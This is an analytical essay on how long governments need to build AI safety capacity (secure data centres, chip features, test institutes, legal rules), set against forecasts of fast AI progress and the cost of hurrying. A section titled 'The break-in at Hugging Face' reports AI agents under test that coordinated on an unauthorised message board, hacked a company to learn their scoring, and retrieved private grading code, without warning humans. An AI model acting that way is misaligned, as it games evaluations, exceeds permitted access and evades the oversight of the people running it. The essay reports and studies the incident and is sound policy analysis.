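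Engineering has since become less of an obstacle. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for Level 5 centres that only run trained models, and concludes that builders could use proven technology. Such a centre would have few outside connections, fixed software and strict limits on entry. But in August 2026, two years after defining the level, RAND was still recommending that someone begin detailed design and prototyping.

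Ordinary data centres are going up much faster. American operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute judged that these buildings were not on track to withstand state attackers. Lava Labs concluded in a separate analysis, reported by SecurityWeek, that operators cannot use existing data centres as a blueprint for secure AI ones. Each year of delay may therefore add buildings that would later need converting or replacing.

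Official guidance has taken time too. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, NIST, the American standards agency, published the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers threats and gaps and includes some basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as voluntary groundwork for later guidelines.

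Hardware that verifies how people use AI chips has to be designed into the chips. According to *Security Architecture*, a technical guide for AI data centres, hardware security features take years to develop, and customers must approach chipmakers early because they cannot influence a finished design. A government would then have to wait for new chips to outnumber the old ones. If every new chip had the feature, the number of chips in use doubled each year, and nobody retired any, half the chips in use would still lack the feature a year after sales began, and a quarter after two years.

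Tests of what AI models can do take months to build. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests leading models, expresses its results as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR published its first horizons in March 2025 and a larger set of tasks the following January, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Within weeks, the best models could do nearly all of the new tasks too, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Harder tasks followed in November, ten months after the January set.

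Part of the delay comes from having people attempt each task for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. Running existing tests on a new model is far quicker, taking METR at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

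Research methods can also stop working. In February 2026, METR reported that its randomised trial of how much AI speeds up programmers had become unreliable, partly because some developers withheld work they expected AI to speed up. Nine months later it had piloted a different design, in which everyone works on the same task with a randomly assigned model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

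Much of the lead time for a public institute can pass before anyone starts building it. Britain announced the taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute in April 2023, opened the institute that November, and published its first test results in May 2024. Germany made its commitment in 2024 but did not decide to found an institute until June 2026.

| Measure | Start | Working date or estimate | Type of evidence | Source |
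|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a new model with existing tasks | Access to the model | At least 1–2 weeks later | Observed | METR |
| Method for measuring research speed-up | February 2026, old method unreliable | November 2026, pilot only | Observed, 9 months | METR, METR |
| Harder set of test tasks | January 2026, previous set published | November 2026 | Observed, 10 months | METR |
| Guidance on secure AI data centres | July 2025, official request | July 2026, first draft only | Observed, 12 months | NIST |
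| British test institute | April 2023, taskforce announced | May 2024, first results | Observed, 13 months | Government announcements |
| German institute | 2024, commitment | June 2026, decision to found it | Observed, about 2 years before building | Government announcements |
| Level 5 security for AI models | 2025, proposals | 2–3 years | Estimate | Nevo, *Security* |
| Level 5 centre for trained models | Detailed design not begun in August 2026 | No date, but technology proven | Estimate | RAND |
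| Security features in AI chips | Agreement with a chipmaker | "Years" | Estimate | *Security Architecture* |

The observed durations are all fairly short, but slow projects that began in the past two years have not had time to finish, so the record is biased towards quick ones. The dates for METR's tasks are publication dates, so the work may have begun before or after the previous release.

Britain's institute partly contradicts Winter and Bullock's claim that such capacity takes years. The British government treated the matter as urgent and had results in 13 months, while Germany took longer than that just to decide.

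### How fast AI is improving

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in one year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10) and a hundredfold in two. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks. If the trend continued, that maximum would rise to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027, and to about 2,700 hours, more than a working year, by November 2028.

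By the time a government finished a two-year project that it began today, AI would therefore be able to do tasks a hundred times longer. Even the ten months between METR's sets of tasks are long enough for horizons to grow more than sixfold, so test designers have to plan for longer tasks than AI can do now, as the electricity company has to plan for future demand.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would still mean growth of between eight- and thirteenfold a year. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an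 error of that size would shift the timing of a warning by only about four months.

Increasing an AI system's time horizon tenfold is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, so a steady doubling time can hide changes in the pace of underlying progress.

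Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to interpret such figures when they first come out. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, as explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the test was nearly saturated, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equivalent to 13 months of progress at the November rate. METR measured 27 hours in November, on different tasks, which is close to Cotra's original forecast.

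Forecasters of AI progress have also changed their minds abruptly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely moved. Even the member of the group who expected a "superhuman AI researcher" soonest gave only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than the best human research team in the world. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

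The change came mainly from METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their most aggressive model had given that result a probability below 4 percent. They then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

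| Method | Forecast | Months from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 | 2 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | 7–9 |
| Extending the trend in how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | About 12 |
| Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | About 18 |

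All four dates fall before a two-year project begun in December 2026 would finish. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also expect that if a company built such a system soon, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. On their forecast, this theft could happen before anyone finished a Level 5 data centre, which should prevent it.

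With forecasts this short, slow projects may not be worth starting. The group gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. If the harm came at the same moment, a capacity started now and ready at the end of 2027 would have a 35 to 65 percent chance of being in time. In the numerical example, building it now would then be worth between −3.7 and 1.7, so it might be worse than doing nothing. With an averted loss of 600 instead of 60, it would be worth between 53 and 107. A government that believes these forecasts should start with measures that take weeks or months, and start slower ones only where they could avert a very large loss.

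Warnings may also reach companies well before they reach governments. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A minister who has to justify spending in public may find such a warning hard to use.

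### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on site for six days.

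METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack over several days. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on the same data, adds that at least 20 agents asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but the investigators found no evidence that any agent tried to.

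OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", meaning a harmful but survivable incident that makes a larger danger evident. About a week later, on July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to a company statement quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR could explain the break-in within about six weeks because it already employed people who knew how to study AI agents. New capacity took longer. By mid-November, OpenAI had brought in outside evaluators who work partly inside the company, though Mowshowitz mentions them without linking them to the break-in. Britain's October budget expanded the AI Security Institute, and the British government planned to make companies report serious incidents, but the timing alone does not show that the break-in prompted either step.

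The clearest official response was a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Legislation was still at the proposal stage. On December 3, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described a new essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed five things that an AI law should contain. None of these responses started a secure data centre, a programme to put verification features into chips, or anything else with a lead time of years.

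Almost five months passed between the break-in and early December. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about two and a half in that time. The numerical example assumed that a government starts building as soon as the warning comes. If it took five months to decide, a capacity with a one-year lead time would have a 49 percent chance of being ready, instead of 61 percent. The value of waiting would fall from 9.1 to 7.4, below the value of 8 from building now. The value of the first stage that leaves six months of work would also fall, from 9.9 to 7.7. If deciding took two years, as in Germany, waiting would be worth about 3.35.

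The break-in may not have been the kind of warning the example requires, because it did not settle whether a catastrophe was coming. It showed that agents could evade isolation and cooperate in a crime, but the damage was limited, and someone who thinks AI is mostly safe could reasonably treat it as a security failure at one company. A government that waits for a warning nobody can dispute will have less time to prepare than one that is ready to act on an incident like this.

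### Why the warning could be longer

METR's horizons come largely from software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and companies can train models directly on such problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics for the same reason, and that it might not extend to other work. METR also found that models do worse on messy tasks. Its horizons compare models with a capable newcomer to a project, who lacks an experienced employee's background.

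Tests of ordinary work support this caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. When METR asked models to design new tests, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the best models "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

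Faster research need not lead to runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepted that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but considered an ever-accelerating feedback loop "far from inevitable". Experiments need computing power, and a shortage of it could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that METR had seen no such bottleneck so far.

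A very capable model does no harm until somebody misuses it or it acts dangerously itself. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new systems slowly, so years may pass between the first evidence that AI could run a power grid and its use to run one. If this lag added two years to every warning, the break-even lead time in the numerical example would rise from 1.26 to 3.26 years. A government could then safely wait for the warning before starting even a data centre that takes three years to build.

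Some dangers have no such lag. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and OpenAI had not released them. A foreign state could steal a model the day its developer finished training it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that criminals need not wait either. The lag is longest for harms that depend on widespread adoption, and shortest for theft, attackers' use of AI and accidents inside the companies that build it. Secure data centres, which guard against theft, are among the safety measures that take longest to put in place, but they may be needed with less warning than most.

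### Measurements that would narrow the range

Researchers could replace several of these guesses with dates. The most useful would be:

- **Secure data centres:** how long one pilot takes from the decision to build it until it passes an attack by expert testers, with the time lost to design, permits, equipment and staff recorded separately.
- **Test suites and research methods:** when work began, as well as when the results appeared.
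- **Dangerous abilities:** when a company's own tests first revealed each ability, when outsiders learned of it, and when it first caused harm. The first interval measures how long a warning stays private, and the second how much time remains for a public response.
- **Official decisions:** how long governments take after each serious incident to approve money or legal powers, and how long they then take to use them.
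- **Real work:** how the same models perform on automatically checked tasks and on work that experienced staff judge, repeated with every major release.

The third of these would help most in deciding whether a government can postpone a secure data centre. If the data centre has a lead time of two to three years and the example's other figures hold, the government could postpone it only if the lag between capability and harm added at least nine to 21 months to every warning. If officials also took five months to decide, the lag would have to add at least 14 to 26 months.

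## Whether money can shorten the building time

A government that starts late may still finish in time if it can pay to build faster. If more money could cut a three-year project to three months, waiting for a warning before starting would be fairly safe. Evidence from companies suggests that the cost of building faster varies widely, and that some steps take the same time however much is spent.

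Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argued that firms often can't copy a successful rival partly because of "time compression diseconomies", the extra cost or lower quality that comes from building the same thing in less time. A business student may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even if the one-year course doubles every input except time. Likewise, a steady rate of research spending adds more know-how than twice that rate for half as long.

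Dierickx and Cool attribute the extra cost of building know-how faster to diminishing returns when time is fixed. As an illustration, suppose a firm gains know-how equal to T × Rᵃ, where T is the number of years, R is spending per year, and a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, doubling R and halving T yields about 71 percent as much know-how. To gain the same amount in half the time, the firm must quadruple its yearly spending, which doubles the total cost.

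### A crash programme in the numerical example

In the numerical example, waiting is worth 3.35 if building takes three years. Suppose the government can instead pay 20 rather than 10 and finish in 18 months. Waiting is then worth:

0.3 × (60 − 20) × exp(−1.5/2) = 0.3 × 40 × 0.472 = 5.7

That is a clear improvement, but building now is still worth more, at 8. Even if the extra speed were free, waiting and then building in 18 months would be worth only 7.1. The next table shows how fast a crash programme must be for waiting to match building now.

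| Total cost of the crash programme | Longest lead time at which waiting is worth 8 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15 months |
| 15 | 13 months |
| 20 | 10 months |
| 25 | 6.5 months |
| 30 | 3 months |

Above a cost of about 33, waiting is worse even if building is instant.

If every halving of the lead time doubles the cost, the best crash programme takes about 15 months, costs 23, and makes waiting worth 5.8. For waiting to be worth 8, each halving must raise the cost by no more than about 46 percent. At 46 percent, the government would cut the lead time to eight months, again at a cost of about 23.

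A government that knew exactly how long it had after a warning could do better, since it would hurry only as much as necessary. If it could build at any speed, with the cost still doubling each time the building time halved, waiting would be worth 9.1, which is more than building now. But this plan relies on some very fast and expensive projects. If no project could be finished in less than 18 months, the plan's value would fall to 6.8, and it beats building now only if that minimum is under about 13 months. With a larger averted loss of 600, building now is worth 170 and the flexible plan 161, even with no limit on speed.

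So two facts about a project matter here, namely how steeply its cost rises with speed and how short its lead time can get.

### Why hurrying costs more

Some steps have to follow others. If such steps take up 12 months of a three-year project, a government that wants to finish in 18 months must do the other 24 months of work in six. If they take up 18 months, it would have no time left for the rest.

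Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, discusses an example of this from the economist Richard Nelson. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to develop. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and develop the best, or build them one at a time until it finds a good one.

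| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 |
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 |

Building two prototypes is quicker and cheaper than building one, because the second costs little and protects against a bad design. Each further prototype saves less time. However many are built, the total cannot fall below 40 months, because even a good design takes 20 months to prototype and then 20 months to develop.

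Pursuing several approaches at once makes sense when the stakes are high and nobody knows which will succeed. American officials first backed five ways of making material for the atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. In December 1941 the centrifuge was among the favourites, but it proved unworkable at the time and officials cancelled its plant within a year.

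Trying everything at once also means paying for experiments that an early success would have made unnecessary. In another of Scherer's examples, each experiment has a 5 percent chance of success and the researchers want a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The cheapest plan over six periods is to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 experiments, stopping after the first success. On average, this takes 2.9 periods and 23 experiments. Running all 60 in the first period cuts the time by about two-thirds but costs 2.6 times as much. Each halving of the time therefore adds 87 percent to the cost, well above the 46 percent at which a crash programme would make waiting worthwhile.

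Speeding up research costs even more if researchers learn from each result what to try next. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, found that expected cost generally rises at an increasing rate as research gets faster. The exceptions include cases where teams working at the same time can learn from one another, which favours running more projects at once.

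New staff also take time to become useful. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from people who are already busy, and coordination gets harder because a team of ten contains 45 pairs of people and a team of 20 contains 190. Brooks called his rule an outrageous oversimplification, and hiring can still help if enough time remains. Suppose ten newcomers join a team of ten and take up half its time for three months, after which they are as productive as everyone else. The team loses 15 person-months of work and then gains ten a month, so it is ahead after four and a half months. Hiring would therefore speed up a project due in a year, but it would delay one due in three months.

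Finally, a builder can save time by starting one stage before the previous one is finished, at the risk of redoing work. A contractor might pour the foundations of a secure data centre before engineers have tested the shielding. If this saves six months but has a 30 percent chance of causing a year of rework, the average saving is only 2.4 months, and in the bad case the centre opens six months later than originally planned. A government with a fixed deadline might reasonably take that risk only if it would otherwise miss the deadline.

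### What studies of companies have found

In the 1960s and 1970s, Edwin Mansfield and his co-workers studied how time and cost were related in 29 product innovations. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) examines why cost rose more steeply with speed in some projects than in others, and how far firms overlapped the stages. It also compares how long each project took with the duration that would have maximised expected profit. These results depend on managers' estimates, including estimates for schedules that the firms never tried.

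Vermeulen and Barkema (2002), in *Pace, Rhythm, and Scope*, used company records instead. They followed 22 firms from one country as they set up foreign subsidiaries between 1967 and 1992. In their model, N subsidiaries opened at an average of s per year change a firm's return on assets, in percentage points, by:

0.412N − 0.108Ns

Opening ten subsidiaries over ten years adds 3.0 points to the return. Opening them over five years adds 2.0 points, and opening them over two years reduces the return by 1.3 points.

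But a firm can also expand too slowly. After ten years, a firm that opens one subsidiary every two years has five and has gained 1.8 points. A firm that opens two a year has 20 and has gained 3.9 points, even though each subsidiary contributes less. In this model, two a year is close to the best pace, and opening more than about four a year does harm.

Firms also gained less if they expanded in bursts with quiet periods between them, or entered many countries or lines of business at once. A safety agency that grew suddenly after a warning and took on cyberattacks, biology and chip monitoring together would be doing both. We can only guess whether the same penalties apply to a public agency. Vermeulen and Barkema expected them to apply mainly to benefits that depend on people in different units learning from each other, and much less to benefits such as cheaper purchasing.

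The firms chose their own pace, so something else about the fast ones may explain their results. All 22 also survived for at least 25 years, so the sample leaves out firms that expanded recklessly and went bankrupt. This could make speed look safer than it was.

A study of British fertility clinics is closer to the work of a test institute, because it measures skill rather than profit. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that the clinics that gained experience fastest improved their success rates less for the same amount of experience. The effect was stronger in clinics that mainly treated complex cases and weaker where someone had the job of coordinating the specialists. The benefit of having a coordinator fits Brooks's view that coordination is part of the problem, and suggests that managers can reduce it.

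### Doubts about how general the effect is

The best evidence that building faster does not generally cost more comes from large construction projects. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated how cost varied with speed in 459 oil and gas projects around the world between 1997 and 2010. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. Only 12 percent of the projects would have cost more if built faster.

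In *The right speed and its value*, the same two researchers and a colleague had started from the opposite premise, that going faster costs more (Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung, 2015). They also assumed that going slowly loses revenue, so each firm has a best speed. They found that oil and gas companies that were better able to build fast were worth more. The two results are compatible if most projects run slower than their cheapest speed. Building slowly can cost more because the company pays managers and rents cranes for longer.

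General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, made a similar objection to Scherer's early work in the 1960s, insisting that the quickest way to develop a weapon was also the cheapest. Scherer accepted that this could be true of slow projects, because of overheads, but argued that beyond some point going faster costs more. The oil and gas figures measure what finishing a month sooner would have saved. They do not show that a company could have halved its building time at no extra cost, which is what a government would need after a warning.

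Two other studies don't help answer this question, though they seem relevant. Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, used records of thousands of American defence contractors' projects and found that a basic research project that lasted 1 percent longer used about 1.27 percent more total staff time. This doesn't mean that hurrying would have saved money, because harder projects take both more time and more people. Fariborzi, Verbeke and Steel, in *Early Internationalization*, combined 426 samples from 378 studies and concluded that entering foreign markets faster is not always better for a firm's performance. But early entry doesn't measure how fast a firm expands, because a firm can enter its first foreign market early and then expand slowly.

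Dierickx and Cool wrote that many kinds of asset do not show the effect. The evidence for it is better for skills and organisations than for buildings, so a government cannot apply a single cost curve to everything it might need.

### What could speed up AI safety capacity

The table applies these mechanisms to the main kinds of safety capacity. The entries are inferences, because nobody has yet run a crash programme for most of these kinds of capacity.

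| Capacity | What money or AI labour could speed up | What may set the minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Writing tasks and code, paying people to attempt tasks | Finding qualified people, fixing faults that appear only in use |
| Test institute | Software, computers, recruitment | Staff experience, companies' trust |
| Secure data centre | Design, software, building work | Permits, power connections, vetting, attack tests on the finished site |
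| Monitoring features in chips | Design and checking | Manufacture, replacement of old chips, agreement between states |
| Legal powers | Research and drafting | Consultation, votes |

Test suites look easiest to build faster. A new set of tasks might need 3,200 hours of human attempts, but the attempts don't depend on one another, so a hundred specialists could finish them in about a week, if an organisation could find that many with the right skills. AI can already do much of the programming, and in METR's 2026 trial people worked about 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one. Deciding what to test is harder to automate, judging by METR's experience with test designs from AI models.

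Construction may be easier to speed up than people expect. RAND's design for a secure centre needs no new technology, and the oil and gas projects suggest that builders of ordinary plants often have time to spare. But the first such centre is partly an experiment. If expert attackers break into it, the engineers must redesign the weak part, rebuild it and test it again. Hiring a second crew would not let them start the redesign before the attack shows which part is weak. Similarly, more vetting officers would shorten the queue for staff checks, but each check would still have to wait for references and other agencies' answers.

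Trust is perhaps the hardest thing to buy. Dierickx and Cool argue that a firm earns its customers' trust through a history of honest dealing, and cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that if you have to buy trust, "you already have some doubts about what you've bought". An AI company that lets a test institute examine an unreleased model risks leaks of its secrets. An institute that has handled such models for three years without a leak can point to that record, which a new institute can't buy. Monitoring between the United States and China would probably require a longer record.

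Long trials are hard to shorten with either money or AI labour. A laboratory can run 12 copies of an AI agent for a month and collect a year's worth of behaviour. This will reveal rare faults that can occur at any time, but not a fault that appears only after an agent has worked on the same project for six months. Faster models may shorten the trial by completing the project sooner, but the people and institutions that the agent deals with will not speed up to match.

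In the numerical example, suppose AI can do the work that takes up two of the three years, and the third year goes to vetting, trials and negotiation. If AI makes its part 1.8 times as fast, roughly the gain in METR's trial, the lead time falls to 2.1 years and waiting is worth 5.2. If AI makes its part ten times as fast, the lead time falls to 1.2 years and waiting is worth 8.2, slightly more than building now. If vetting, trials and negotiation take 18 months instead of a year, waiting is worth less than 8 however much AI speeds up the rest.

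The same progress could also make the danger arrive sooner. If AI made its part of the work ten times as fast but also cut the average warning from two years to one, waiting would be worth only 4.5. A government that plans to rely on AI labour after a warning is therefore betting that AI will speed up its preparations more than it speeds up the danger.

The government could avoid taking that bet on the whole project by starting with the permits, the vetting and the agreements with AI companies, and leaving the computers and most of the programming until there is a warning. These early steps may also be fairly cheap. In Lichtenberg's data, contractors with unfinished projects planned to use about 30 percent more staff time in the next year than their yearly average so far, though roughly half of that increase reflected plans they did not carry out. If the slow steps cost 2 and left only six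 months of work, they would be worth 9.9, like the first stage in the earlier example, and the government would not need a crash programme.

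## Whether safety work done early keeps its value

Early work on vetting, tests or rules is worth paying for only if its results are still useful when the danger arrives. Some of it will be out of date by then. Other work may become so much cheaper that a government would have done better to wait. AI is already cutting the cost of some research very quickly.

In the numerical example, the ageing of capacity matters more than a later fall in its cost. If capacity built today could avert only a fraction k of the loss by the time a government needs it, building now is worth 18k − 10. With a three-year lead time, waiting is worth 3.35, so building now is better only if k is above about 0.74. Halving the cost of capacity after a warning would raise the value of waiting only to 3.7, and eliminating the cost would raise it only to 4.0, because a three-year project would still be too late 78 percent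 of the time. Cheaper research is therefore a good reason to delay a slow project only if the research also becomes much faster.

### What to do early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then learn that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth the expected value of the same research done later.

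Other work is worth more if people do it early. A field heading in the wrong direction loses less if somebody corrects it soon. People who train early in their careers can use that training for longer. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later, and Ord thought that such growth could make early work ten times as valuable. Some research also has to be done in a long sequence of steps, but Ord was least sure about this reason for starting early, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

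Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific dangers until later. Poor foresight does the least harm to the value of money, political influence and committed supporters, because people can redirect them. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives a new field academic standing.

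That advice assumed plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. In March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he put his own median for AI that transforms the world at 2038, 12 years away, with an 80 percent range of three to 100 years. By his own argument, specific research should now take a larger share of the effort. He wants governments to prepare more for AI that arrives early, but suspects that specialists in AI risk may already be focusing too much on that possibility. Books, new research fields and organisations take years to have much effect, but he sees only about a one in five chance of such AI within five years. He also warns against plans that depend on today's politicians, leading companies or technology, all of which may have changed by 2035.

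In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) had already questioned how much specific work could wait. If AI arrives soon, only people already working on safety can help, so each extra year of their work adds more than it would if AI arrived late, after many people had had decades to make it safe.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. He compares work for AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away (L, for later):

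value of S work / value of L work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

- p is the probability that AI arrives in that period.
- n is how relevant work done today would be.
- r is the total work that the problem will receive before AI arrives.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed each ratio. Their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though the researchers thought AI was more than four times as likely to arrive late.

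A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that each total grows exponentially. The comparison then depends on the work already done on each problem, h:

value of S work / value of L work = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

With a median guess of 3 for the last ratio, the answer is 0.66, which makes work for late AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. But the answer in the first model ranges from 0.12 with the lowest guesses to 153 with the highest.

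Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ends in 2035, close to Ord's current median, so the two periods now look about equally likely. If the other guesses still held, the models would give 15 and 3, and both would favour work aimed at early AI. But those guesses are 11 years old. Much recent safety work assumes AI will arrive soon, so the ratio of past work has probably fallen. If it fell below 1, the second model would favour late AI again.

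### How quickly tests, research and rules have aged

Tests of what AI can do have not stayed useful for long. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Within weeks, the best models could do nearly all of METR's January 2026 tasks. The software that runs the tests and the skill of writing them stay useful much longer than the tasks.

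The record for safety research is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on small models with roughly two to seven billion weights. For every fault, the method chosen for further testing still worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Agents that tried to improve the score on only one test did not find methods that worked more generally.

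That is encouraging, but the larger model was from the same period, not a later one, and the gap to the leading systems is greater than a factor of 4.7. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means that the strong model ends up no better than the weaker one, and 1 means that it reaches its full ability. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and AI agents then reached 0.97 in five more, for about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the method brought no improvement in production, so a funder who had paid for it in advance would have gained little.

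Rules can also become outdated within months. Winter and Bullock point out that DeepSeek's R1 model would soon have made the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 more or less obsolete. Their figure of less than $6 million covers only the final training run of R1's base model. It leaves out earlier experiments, the further training that turned the base model into R1, salaries and the purchase of chips, so it does not show what R1 cost to develop. It is better evidence about SB 1047, because the bill counted only the cost of training, and the further training would have had to cost more than $94 million to bring R1 over the threshold. The bill would still have covered expensive models, but it would have missed a cheap one that was about as capable.

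Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would apply only to very large businesses.

Political changes can end a rule, as can technological ones. The American government abandoned a proposed reporting rule for AI developers after President Trump revoked the Biden-era order behind it. The European Union's AI Act has a different weakness. It attaches certain duties to models instead of the companies that make them, so when a company modifies an existing model, it is often unclear whether the result counts as a new model with its own duties.

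### Leaving the research to AI

Ord noted in 2014 that later researchers might have better tools. AI could make that a much stronger reason to wait. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which could also work on safety.

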